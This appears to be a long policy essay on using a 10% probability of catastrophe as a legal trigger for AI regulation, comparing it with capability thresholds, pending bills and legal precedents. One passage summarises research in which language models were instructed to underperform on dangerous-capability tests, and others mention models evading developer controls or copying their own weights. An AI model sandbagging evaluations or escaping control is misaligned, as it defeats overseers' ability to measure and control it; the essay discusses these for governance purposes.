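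The EU relies more openly on capability. Its AI Act puts general-purpose models into a systemic-risk category if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed the most advanced models. It presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, so it knows by then whether its model will probably be in the category. But a model can be among the most advanced without being especially dangerous, and the duties the EU attaches to the category are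 far milder than the consequences of a WMD label.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further than the state laws. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Wilful violations would be crimes, and fines could reach $10 million a day for each violation.

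Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, information that four House members had to request after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The bill would also stop other parts of the federal government from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented the June order, which the Commerce Department justified by the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

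"Imminent" is less strict than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself can be further off. A model with a small but material chance of causing a disaster in five years arguably presents that risk already. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, reads the power more narrowly and wants the government to have ways of acting earlier. A court would probably have to decide which reading is right.

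The bill had five sponsors, three Republicans and two Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December.

Anthropic's AEGIS draft, which the Zeteo article attacked, has a shorter list of dangers that omits chemical and nuclear weapons. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model, while under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could act first and the courts would generally have to wait for a final order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called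 Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) made much the same complaint as Zeteo, objecting that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently not be enough to block a model.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the superintelligence ban, includes systems that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That could arguably cover some existing models, depending on which tasks count. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, uses a narrower phrase, systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference between matching and surpassing matters because the penalties include prison and a "corporate death penalty", which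 presumably means dissolving the company. The summary also covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Although this is framed as a capability, no laboratory can measure it by running the test to the end, so this part of the definition has the same defect as a ban on whatever could cause extinction.

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it judged unsafe, but they had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An earlier Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, was closer to the 10% rule because it would require tests, run by the Energy Department, of the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" such as loss of control (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push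 federal oversight into frontier AI*). But it used computing power, not this likelihood, to decide which systems it covered.

### The probability inside "material risk"

Most of these texts still depend on a probability. A risk can be foreseeable even if it is very unlikely, so the word "material" has to separate the risks that count from those that don't. One regulator might treat a 1% chance of 60 deaths as material, and another might require 20%. Both could defend their reading, and a company with a 5% estimate wouldn't know whether its risk was material.

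The FRONTIER Act makes the hidden calculation easier to see because it would have independent verifiers judge whether a company had reduced a model's risk enough for the benefits to outweigh it, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. This test weighs expected harm without setting a numerical threshold, and it could reverse the 10% rule's results for two of the systems compared earlier. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, a 10% chance of killing 60 people is an expected loss of about $85 million. A popular model could easily bring more benefit than that and pass. A 9% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of roughly $10,000 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year, so that system would fail.

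The FRONTIER Act produces the more sensible result in both cases, but it requires verifiers to estimate probabilities, which supporters of capability tests hoped to avoid. A vague term like "material" is more tolerable here than in a law on possessing WMD, because misjudging it would usually lead to an order to improve the safeguards and would never lead to prison.

### Tripwires

A capability threshold moves the hard judgement to an earlier stage. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if they aren't. He calls capability X a tripwire.

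One of his six tripwires is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Two others are the ability to help a moderately resourced state with such weapons and the ability to help one with cyberattacks. The remaining three are the ability to find or exploit serious software flaws much faster, to make persuasion much cheaper, and to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

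Karnofsky proposes using "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run, to show whether a model has reached a tripwire. In the weapons case, the model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a trial is slow and expensive, so developers would begin with easier tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that can't answer basic questions about germs won't get an amateur through the whole process. If a model passes the easy tests, the developer has to run harder ones. If it passes the limit eval too, Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

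He chooses his tripwires by risk, looking for abilities with a "nontrivial likelihood" of causing over $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial likelihood" of causing over $10 billion. He gives neither phrase a number. If he means both to represent the same expected damage, "substantial" is ten times as likely as "nontrivial", which would fit 10% and 1% but also 50% and 5%. He admits that such choices involve judgement calls, but experts make them once, when they write the list, whereas the 10% rule requires a new judgement for every system that comes before a court.

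OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, works in a similar way. It sets two thresholds for abilities in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

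"Sufficiently" is another unstated probability, and OpenAI decides what it means. The company has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A legislature could hardly let companies loosen a criminal law for that reason, even if it makes commercial sense.

### One model under both tests

In a hypothetical trial, ten amateurs use a model that is very good at biology to attempt a harmless task as difficult as making a dangerous pathogen, and six succeed. The capability test classifies a model as dangerous if at least five succeed, so this model is dangerous under that test. For the 10% rule, a catastrophe in this example means more than 1,000 deaths, and the period is five years.

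Suppose that ten groups try to use the model for an attack over those five years. The safeguards stop most of them. A group that gets past the safeguards has a 20% chance of killing more than 1,000 people, lower than the success rate in the trial because it also has to obtain materials and avoid the police. Assume that none of the groups could succeed without the model, and that their attempts are independent. If b is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards and s is the chance of success after that, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

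> P = 1 − (1 − b × s)¹⁰

If the safeguards let 5% of attempts through, each attempt has a 1% chance of success and P is 9.6%. The last row of the table shows a smaller version of the model that helps only one amateur in ten and gives an attacker a 2% chance of success.

| Version and release | Attempts that get past the safeguards | Dangerous under the capability test? | Probability of catastrophe | WMD under the 10% rule? |
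|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, vetted laboratories only | 0.5% | Yes | 1.0% | No |
| Full model, public, strong safeguards | 5% | Yes | 9.6% | No |
| Full model, public, weaker safeguards | 10% | Yes | 18% | Yes |
| Full model, open weights | 100% | Yes | 89% | Yes |
| Small model, open weights | 100% | No | 18% | Yes |

The two tests give different results in the first, second and last rows. The capability test gives the full model the same label whether its risk is 1% or 89%, because it doesn't account for safeguards or the likelihood that anyone will misuse the system. It also doesn't label the small model as a weapon of mass destruction, although that model is more dangerous when openly released than the full model is behind good safeguards. Making possession a crime under the capability test would be a serious mistake, because it would criminalize the vetted laboratories in the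 first row.

The 10% rule separates the cases more sensibly, but it depends on figures that nobody can observe. Although a regulator can watch ten amateurs in a laboratory, it can't count the terrorist groups that will try to use a model over the next five years. If 10% of attempts got past the safeguards instead of 5%, the rule would classify the public model as a weapon of mass destruction.

Adding a purpose test helps with the clearest cases. The vetted laboratories would have a permitted purpose and suitable controls, and a company that published the full model's weights would struggle to justify doing so. The second and third rows would remain difficult because both companies sell the same assistant for the same purpose and differ only in how well their safeguards work.

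### Using risk to set the capability threshold

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung take a middle position in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what society cares about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds to make decisions. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk estimates could inform decisions more directly if they become more reliable.

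A legislature could set 10% as the highest acceptable probability and leave an agency to set the capability thresholds. In the biology model, with ten attempts and safeguards that let 5% of them through, P stays below 10% as long as the AI system gives an attacker less than about a 21% chance of success on each attempt that gets through. With open weights, the limit falls to about 1%. The agency would publish one threshold for models behind tested safeguards and another, about 20 times stricter, for models that anyone can download. It would also have to work out which trial results corresponded to those limits. A developer would then need to know only how it planned to release its model and how the model did in the trial.

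The agency's assumptions could still be wrong. If there were 20 attempts, both limits would be about half as high. But critics could dispute the number of attempts during a public consultation, before anyone had broken the law, which seems much better than arguing about it in a criminal trial. The agency could also revise the number for future models. This approach keeps some of the appeal of the 10% rule, because elected politicians would still have to say openly how much risk is too much. However, the 10% would no longer be a legal definition of a weapon, and a legislature could just as easily choose 1%.

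### Missed abilities and old lists

Capability tests can also give wrong results. If a model can help 60% of amateurs succeed, a trial with ten amateurs has about a one in six chance of producing fewer than five successes, which would lead the regulator to wrongly clear the model. With 100 amateurs and a threshold of 50 successes, the chance of this error falls below 2%, but the trial costs far more.

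A bigger trial doesn't help if the testers use the model badly. People often find better instructions and tools after a model's release, and somebody with the weights can train it further. A model might also perform badly on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed language models to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models did so while still doing well on harmless ones. The experiment shows that the models can follow such an instruction, but not that they would underperform without one. Still, a regulator should trust a test that finds a dangerous ability more than one that finds nothing.

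The list of abilities also goes out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes schedules of specific chemicals for its inspectors to monitor, and these left out the Novichok nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Its members decided to add them only in 2019, a year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the general purpose criterion doesn't depend on the schedules. A list of dangerous AI abilities would need a similar general clause. Karnofsky mostly limits his list to things that at least some humans can already do, which makes it easier to test but leaves out much of what people fear from superintelligence.

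The same thing can happen to compute thresholds. An article summarised in the Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls legal rules that don't match their purpose "governance misspecification", and examines whether compute thresholds are an example. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model, so a dangerous system could eventually fall below 10²⁶ operations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow a new definition only if Congress approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

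## How law and public agencies already use probability as a trigger

Courts and public agencies already base decisions on how likely something is, though they rarely calculate the probability. Gentry (2022) notes that American law openly acknowledges probabilities in only some areas, and blames judges' discomfort with statistics for inconsistent rules built on arbitrary thresholds. In an ordinary injury claim, a plaintiff can win full damages by showing a 51% chance that the defendant caused the injury, but usually gets nothing at 49%. The law therefore already uses sharp thresholds, but it is less clear that any existing rule supports using one to decide whether a company possesses a weapon of mass destruction.

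### Asylum

The best-known 10% figure in American law comes from a refugee case. Luz Marina Cardoza-Fonseca, a Nicaraguan, had overstayed a visit to the United States. According to her evidence, her brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his politics, and she believed the Sandinista government knew they had fled together.

In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that asylum applicants need only a "well-founded fear" of persecution and don't have to show that it is more likely than not. An immigration judge had applied the stricter test to both of Cardoza-Fonseca's requests, one for asylum and one to stop her deportation automatically, and refused them. The Court held that the stricter test applied only to the deportation request. It cited a legal scholar's example of a country where every tenth adult man is killed or sent to a labour camp, and where anyone who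 escapes has good reason to fear going back. The Court added that nothing in the United Nations definition of a refugee excludes someone with only "a 10% chance of being shot, tortured, or otherwise persecuted".

The Court declined to set out a detailed test and left the immigration authorities to work one out case by case, so 10% did not become the legal threshold. Lower courts have since repeated the figure, and in 2001 a federal appeals court wrote that even a 10% chance may be enough.

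Immigration judges work through a list of questions rather than calculate the chance of persecution. The Board of Immigration Appeals had described this method two years before the ruling, and Justice Lewis Powell defended it in his dissent, writing, "Governments rarely persecute people by the numbers." A judge first decides which of the applicant's claims about past events are probably true, then asks whether the applicant has a belief or characteristic that the persecutor wants to punish, whether the persecutor knows about it or could easily find out, and whether the persecutor is able and inclined to act. After the ruling, the Board kept the list, changed it slightly in applicants' favour, and began asking whether a reasonable person in the applicant's position would be afraid.

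An AI regulator could use a similar list, asking whether a system is able to cause a catastrophe, whether anyone wants to use it for that, and whether the safeguards would stop them. But the 10% threshold would then have little effect on the decision, and officials might reach very different answers. When Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two colleagues compared American asylum decisions in 2007, they found one judge in Miami who granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building who granted it to 88%.

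The asylum test also has a much milder consequence than the WMD label. Passing it only makes an applicant eligible for asylum, which the attorney general can still refuse. In one case the Board protected an Afghan man from deportation to Afghanistan but refused him asylum, so the government could still have sent him to Pakistan. Applicants have an automatic right not to be deported to a country only if the probability of persecution there is above 50%. The 10% rule would make legal consequences mandatory, possibly including prison, at a much lower probability.

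The asylum case still gives supporters of the rule an argument. The asylum threshold is low because sending someone back to be shot is much worse than wrongly letting someone stay. Likewise, failing to restrict a catastrophic AI system is much worse than wrongly restricting a safe one. That is a good reason for the government to step in at a low probability, but a weaker reason for punishing anyone, which asylum law doesn't do.

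### Benzene at work

In the 1970s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to reduce workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit industry could manage, so it cut the permitted concentration in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, ELR's summary of the case, describes the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best". In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a safe workplace does not mean a risk-free one, and that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could set a limit.

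Stevens explained "significant" with two examples. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens let the agency decide where to draw the line between them, saying that he was not imposing a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA has since treated one death per thousand workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant.

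The agency now had to estimate the risk, and it could do so because researchers had followed workers exposed to benzene and counted the cases of leukaemia. In 1987 it estimated that a career at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, and that a career at 1 part per million would cause about 10. It then adopted the limit of 1 part per million that the Court had rejected. The Court's demand for an estimate made the rule much better supported, but it also left workers under the old limit of 10 parts per million for another seven years. A 10% threshold would have allowed that old limit, because its estimated risk was 9.5%.

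Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, finds low-probability cut-offs throughout American risk regulation. He defines them broadly, as any instruction to consider whether an outcome's probability is above or below a low threshold. Most of these rules guide how an agency acts on a risk to a large group and don't determine whether a person is a criminal.

The Benzene case also raised a problem that a 10% statute would have to solve. Stevens said that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that the risk was significant, which is a probability about a probability. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the pessimistic experts are right and an AI system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that the optimists are right and the figure is 2%. The overall probability is

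> 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2% = 9.8%

On this calculation, the system is not a WMD. In a civil case, the government could win by arguing that the figure is more likely than not above 10%. In a criminal case, the government should lose, because 60% is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Unless the statute specifies which approach to use, the same evidence could support different results.

### Lead in petrol

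Environmental law offers a precedent for rejecting a fixed probability threshold. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health". In 1973 the agency decided that lead in petrol presented a significant risk, particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to cut it in steps over five years. The additive's manufacturers wanted proof of actual harm, and one of them, Ethyl, argued that harm at least had to be probable.

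The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright wrote that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm" and has no fixed probability, so either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a lesser one can endanger the public. He relied partly on an earlier case in which a mining company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Nobody had proved that swallowing the fibres caused cancer, but another appeals court had found a danger because cancer is so serious.

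On this reasoning, the 10% rule is flawed because it covers a 10% chance of 60 deaths but not a 9% chance of human extinction.

The EPA couldn't say how many children had been harmed by lead in petrol, because people also swallowed lead in food and old paint, and nobody could tell where the lead in their blood had come from. But officials knew that lead was poisonous, that people absorbed it from the air, and that about 90% of the lead in the air came from cars. They published three versions of their scientific case and invited comments on the earlier ones before they issued the final rule. Blood tests later supported them, showing that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

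Wright also tied the strength of the evidence required to the severity of the response. The EPA had ordered a gradual reduction in lead, and the court in the Lake Superior case had given the mining company a reasonable time to stop. Another part of the Clean Air Act, which forces every state to draw up plans for controlling a pollutant whatever the cost, requires a finding of actual harm first. Wright thought the stricter requirement was reasonable because the plans would be so disruptive. Designating an AI system a WMD and making its possession a crime would be more disruptive still, so his opinion supports acting early against a dangerous system but gives little support to the designation.

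### From a barge to a revolution

Judge Learned Hand gave the expected-harm test its classic form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge full of flour had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He called the probability of an accident P, the resulting loss L and the burden of preventing it B, and reasoned that the owner was negligent if

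> B < P × L

Judge Learned Hand put no numbers into his negligence formula, and judges and juries seldom do. They usually apply it after an accident, when they know what went wrong and roughly what it cost. Barges break loose fairly often, flour has a market price, and an owner who loses the case pays damages that insurance may cover.

Helmreich and Pritchard, in *Against the Odds*, describe this weighing of probability, severity and burden as the standard test of due care, but they object to relying purely on probability. They favour a "modal" test, based roughly on how easily the injury could have happened. An AI system might fail that test if a single stolen password could lead to disaster, even if theft was unlikely.

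Four years after the barge case, the Supreme Court used Hand's reasoning to uphold prison sentences for the leaders of the American Communist Party. A jury had convicted eleven of them of conspiring to organise a party that taught the violent overthrow of the government. Under earlier decisions, the government could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". Prosecutors had presented no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Dennis v. United States*. Hand, who heard the first appeal, wondered how long a government must wait to act after discovering such a conspiracy, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Dennis v. United States*. He upheld the convictions by asking instead whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified restricting speech.

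In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted Judge Learned Hand's test, which discounts the gravity of an evil by its improbability. It upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders, all but one of whom had been sentenced to five years in prison. The trial had lasted nine months and produced a record of 16,000 pages, but nobody had to estimate how improbable a revolution was. The trial judge ruled on the danger himself and told the jurors it was not their concern. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing the lead opinion, pointed to the party's discipline, communist uprisings abroad and tension with the Soviet Union. He refused to make the probability of success the criterion, because even a doomed uprising would do damage, and conceded that the test was not "a neat, mathematical formulary".

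Vinson was right that a government can't always wait until a plot is about to succeed. But Hand's formula stops restraining anyone when the feared harm is vast enough. Suppose a judge considers a revolution a million times worse than imprisoning eleven people for their speech. Prison is then justified if it has more than a one in a million chance of preventing the revolution. No trial could show whether the real chance was one in 100,000 or one in 100 million, so the severity of the harm settles the case before anyone looks at the evidence. This is the weakness behind Pascal's mugging, with real defendants. After the ruling, prosecutors charged more than 100 other party members. (The "one percent doctrine" about terrorism later applied similar reasoning to foreign policy.)

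The Court narrowed the law in 1957 and replaced the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had threatened "revengeance" at a rally. Under *Brandenburg*, a state can punish advocacy only if the speaker is trying to bring about "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The gravity of the harm no longer makes up for a low probability. Someone who calls for a revolution at some indefinite future time is protected, even though a revolution would be far worse than a street fight that another speaker could be punished for inciting.

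Masur's *Probability Thresholds* (2007) defends this change. He calls the new test a probability threshold, a minimum likelihood that a threat must reach before it counts in the constitutional balance. The threshold corrects for two biases. The government usually knows more about the threat than the defendant does, and judges, like other people without training in risk, overestimate dangers that are very unlikely but emotionally powerful. In an experiment on the second bias cited by Sunstein (2002), people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threatened loss was $20 in cash, the amounts were $1 and $18.

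This is the best legal argument for a fixed number in the 10% rule. Human extinction is more frightening than an electric shock, and a judge who had to weigh it against a company's lost revenue would probably decide for the government however unlikely extinction was. With a minimum probability, the government would also have to prove that the harm was at least that likely.

The analogy has limits. An AI company usually knows more than the government because it has the model and the test results, so Masur's first bias is reversed. *Brandenburg* also protects political speech, which a democracy has special reasons to tolerate, and opponents often have time to answer a speaker before anyone acts. An AI system's first serious attempt to escape control may leave no time to respond before the harm occurs. "Likely" also presumably means much more than 10%, so the *Brandenburg* test, if copied exactly,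 would not cover some very dangerous systems.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring both a minimum probability and a minimum expected harm. With minimums of 1% and 176,000 expected deaths, the law would cover a 9% chance of extinction but not a one-in-a-million chance of extinction or a 10% chance of 60 deaths. The minimum probability would give judges a reason to examine the evidence on probability before a very large harm dominated the calculation.

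### What an exporter knows

American export rules count an exporter's awareness of a "high probability" of weapons use as knowledge. Regulators can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

The exporter makes the first estimate, using a list of "red flags" published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. These include a customer who won't say what the product is for and an order that doesn't suit the buyer's business, such as sophisticated computers for a small bakery. An exporter that sees a red flag has to ask questions, and if the answers don't resolve the concern, it can hold the shipment or apply for a licence. The bureau has never said what percentage counts as a high probability, but 10% is unlikely to qualify.

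A vague probability causes less trouble here because the uncertainty is about a fact concerning one customer, which the exporter can often check with a phone call or a visit. An exporter who is too cautious delays a sale. An exporter who wilfully exports without a required licence can go to prison, but having a suspicious customer isn't a crime in itself.

The rule on avoiding facts would be worth copying in a law against knowingly possessing a dangerous AI system. If knowledge included deliberately avoiding the facts, a developer could not skip the obvious tests and then claim ignorance. The rule would work best with a list of red flags for AI, such as a model trying to copy its own weights, so that developers know which facts they may not ignore.

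### The asteroid thresholds

Asteroid warnings use the same 10% threshold as the proposed rule. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies set up on a UN recommendation, sends a notification when an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It recommends that governments start preparing on the ground when the chance exceeds 10%, the object is more than about 20 metres across and the impact would come within 20 years. The one-sentence version of the AI rule lacks both the minimum size in these thresholds and the time limit that applies to preparations.

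In December 2024, astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 the probability of impact had passed 1%, the threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification, and the network issued one on 29 January. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

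The sharp rise and fall didn't mean that anyone had made a mistake. Early observations leave a long corridor of places where the asteroid might be when it crosses the Earth's path. In a simplified version of the calculation, where every place in the corridor is equally likely,

> probability of impact ≈ width of the Earth / length of the corridor

The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so a corridor 1.27 million km long gives a 1% chance of impact. New observations shorten the corridor. The probability rises as long as the Earth is still inside it, reaching 3.1% when the corridor is about 410,000 km long, and falls almost to zero once the Earth is outside it.

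The system worked as intended. Astronomers around the world pointed more telescopes at the asteroid. NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1% and the European Space Agency's separate estimate peaked at 2.8%, both below the 10% that would have triggered preparations on the ground. The response didn't accuse anyone, so there was no accusation to withdraw when the danger disappeared.

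An AI system's estimated risk could also rise and fall as developers learned more. A test might reveal an alarming ability and raise the estimate from 6% to 12%, and a month later engineers might find that the model could use the ability only under artificial conditions. A duty to report the result and run more tests could then be lifted without much harm, but a company could not recover so easily if it had already deleted its model or its staff were facing prosecution.

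### Nuclear-powered spacecraft

Some spacecraft carry plutonium, whose heat supplies their electricity, and an accident at launch could scatter it. Under a presidential memorandum from August 2019, the head of the agency responsible for the mission can approve most government launches of this kind. The decision moves to the White House if there is at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, five times the annual limit for American nuclear workers.

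Under the same memorandum, the chance of such an exposure should be no higher than 1 in 100,000. A mission with a 1 in 500,000 risk can therefore still fly, but a more senior official has to take responsibility for it.

As with reactors and airliners, engineers calculate the probability by breaking an accident into steps. If one rocket in 50 fails, one failure in 100 breaks open the plutonium container, and one broken container in 200 exposes somebody to more than 25 rem, the result is

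> 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/200 = 1/1,000,000

These figures are only illustrative, but engineers have evidence for each step. They know how often rockets fail, and they have burned plutonium containers and fired them at hard surfaces to see what breaks them. Independent specialists review the analysis of the riskier missions. The final number is still uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but a mistake near the threshold may only mean that the wrong official signs the approval.

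This threshold is 100,000 times lower than 10%, and it covers harm far smaller than a catastrophe, since a high dose to one person is enough. The government can set it so low because crossing it leads to more scrutiny and doesn't automatically ban the launch. A comparable AI law could require a cabinet secretary's approval for a system with a fairly low estimated probability of catastrophe, without declaring the system a weapon.

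### Where such triggers work

The table compares these rules with a version of the 10% rule that makes possession a crime.

| Trigger | Evidence available | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded fear of persecution | The applicant's history and conditions in the country | Eligibility for asylum |
| Significant risk at work | Death rates among exposed workers | An exposure limit |
| Danger from a fuel additive | Emissions, blood tests and known toxicity | A phased reduction |
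| Gravity discounted by improbability | The party's doctrine and world events | Prison |
| High probability of a weapons use | The customer's business and answers | A licence requirement |
| 1% or 10% chance of an asteroid impact | Telescope observations | A notification, then preparations |
| 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a radiation dose | Rocket failures and container tests | White House approval |
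| 10% chance of an AI catastrophe | Capability tests and expert opinion | Prison for possession |

The last row most resembles the *Dennis* test, which the Supreme Court abandoned. Both combine a severe punishment with a probability that nobody can measure well. In the rules that have worked better, reaching the number usually triggers a procedure, and a company breaks the law by ignoring that procedure. An exporter breaks the law by shipping without a licence, and a refiner by selling petrol with too much lead. Under a possession law, a developer could commit a crime simply because an estimate had changed.

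Criminal law sometimes punishes people for taking a risk, and Pennsylvania's highest court once used a percentage in a murder case. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a teenager had loaded one bullet into a five-chamber revolver, pointed it at a friend and pulled the trigger three times. The court upheld his murder conviction and put the chance of a shot at 60% or more. But the court could estimate that chance by counting the chambers, and the victim had died. A supporter of the 10% rule could still fairly argue that a developer who knowingly takes a 10% chance of killing a million people is more reckless than the teenager, and the argument would be strong if a prosecutor could prove the 10% figure.

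AI shares some features with the cases where a probability trigger works. Regulators can observe what a model does in a test and how often its safeguards fail, much as engineers can test a plutonium container. But they can't count future attackers, and they have no record of superintelligent systems to calculate a failure rate from. The evidence on misuse is perhaps comparable to what the EPA had on lead, and there is much less evidence on loss of control.

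The consequence is easier to fix because Congress can choose it. An estimate of 10% could trigger an immediate report to the government, an outside review and a temporary halt until a senior official decided what to do next. The company would face criminal penalties if it hid the estimate or defied the halt. This would keep the 10% threshold and most of the protection, but supporters of the rule would lose the "weapon of mass destruction" label. A halt might also come too late for a system that had already escaped its developer's control.

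Congress could also provide for court review. Judges who can't check the technical work can still examine how the experts reached their answer, as they have done for benzene and lead. For dangers from scientific research, Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risks*, proposes that courts use "qualitative meta-analysis", which means judging how far to trust a risk assessment without redoing the science. A court could use this approach to reject a careless estimate of 2% or 20%. The approach would help much less in choosing between careful estimates of 8% and 12%, and under the 10% rule that choice would decide whether the system is treated as a weapon of mass destruction.

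## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of ten or more. A court could probably handle a smaller disagreement, such as one between 8% and 12%. Some critics think that none of the experts' estimates should be used in a law.

### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument most fully in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement.

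A car insurer estimates risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer treats as similar, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

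Theory can be used to estimate the probability of an asteroid catastrophe. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would ruin world agriculture. Some forecasters have tried to predict advanced AI from the amount of computation in a human brain. The two critics consider the assumptions behind that method much shakier than those used for asteroids, and the method doesn't address loss of control.

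In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates can rest only on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't mind companies using these forecasts privately, but they object when a government restricts people's freedom because of an estimate it can't explain to them. This objection is especially strong against the 10% rule, since a developer could go to prison because of someone's personal judgement.

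Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't necessarily show that someone can estimate the probability of rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. She overestimates rare events, sometimes enormously, yet under a common scoring method it would take around 100 million forecasts for her record to look reliably worse. The problem is much smaller at 10%. By the same formula, the record of a forecaster who never went below 10% would look reliably worse after about 10,000 forecasts, and roughly 1,000 should be enough if both people answered the same questions. But most of those questions would be about things like elections, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting elections carries over to AI.

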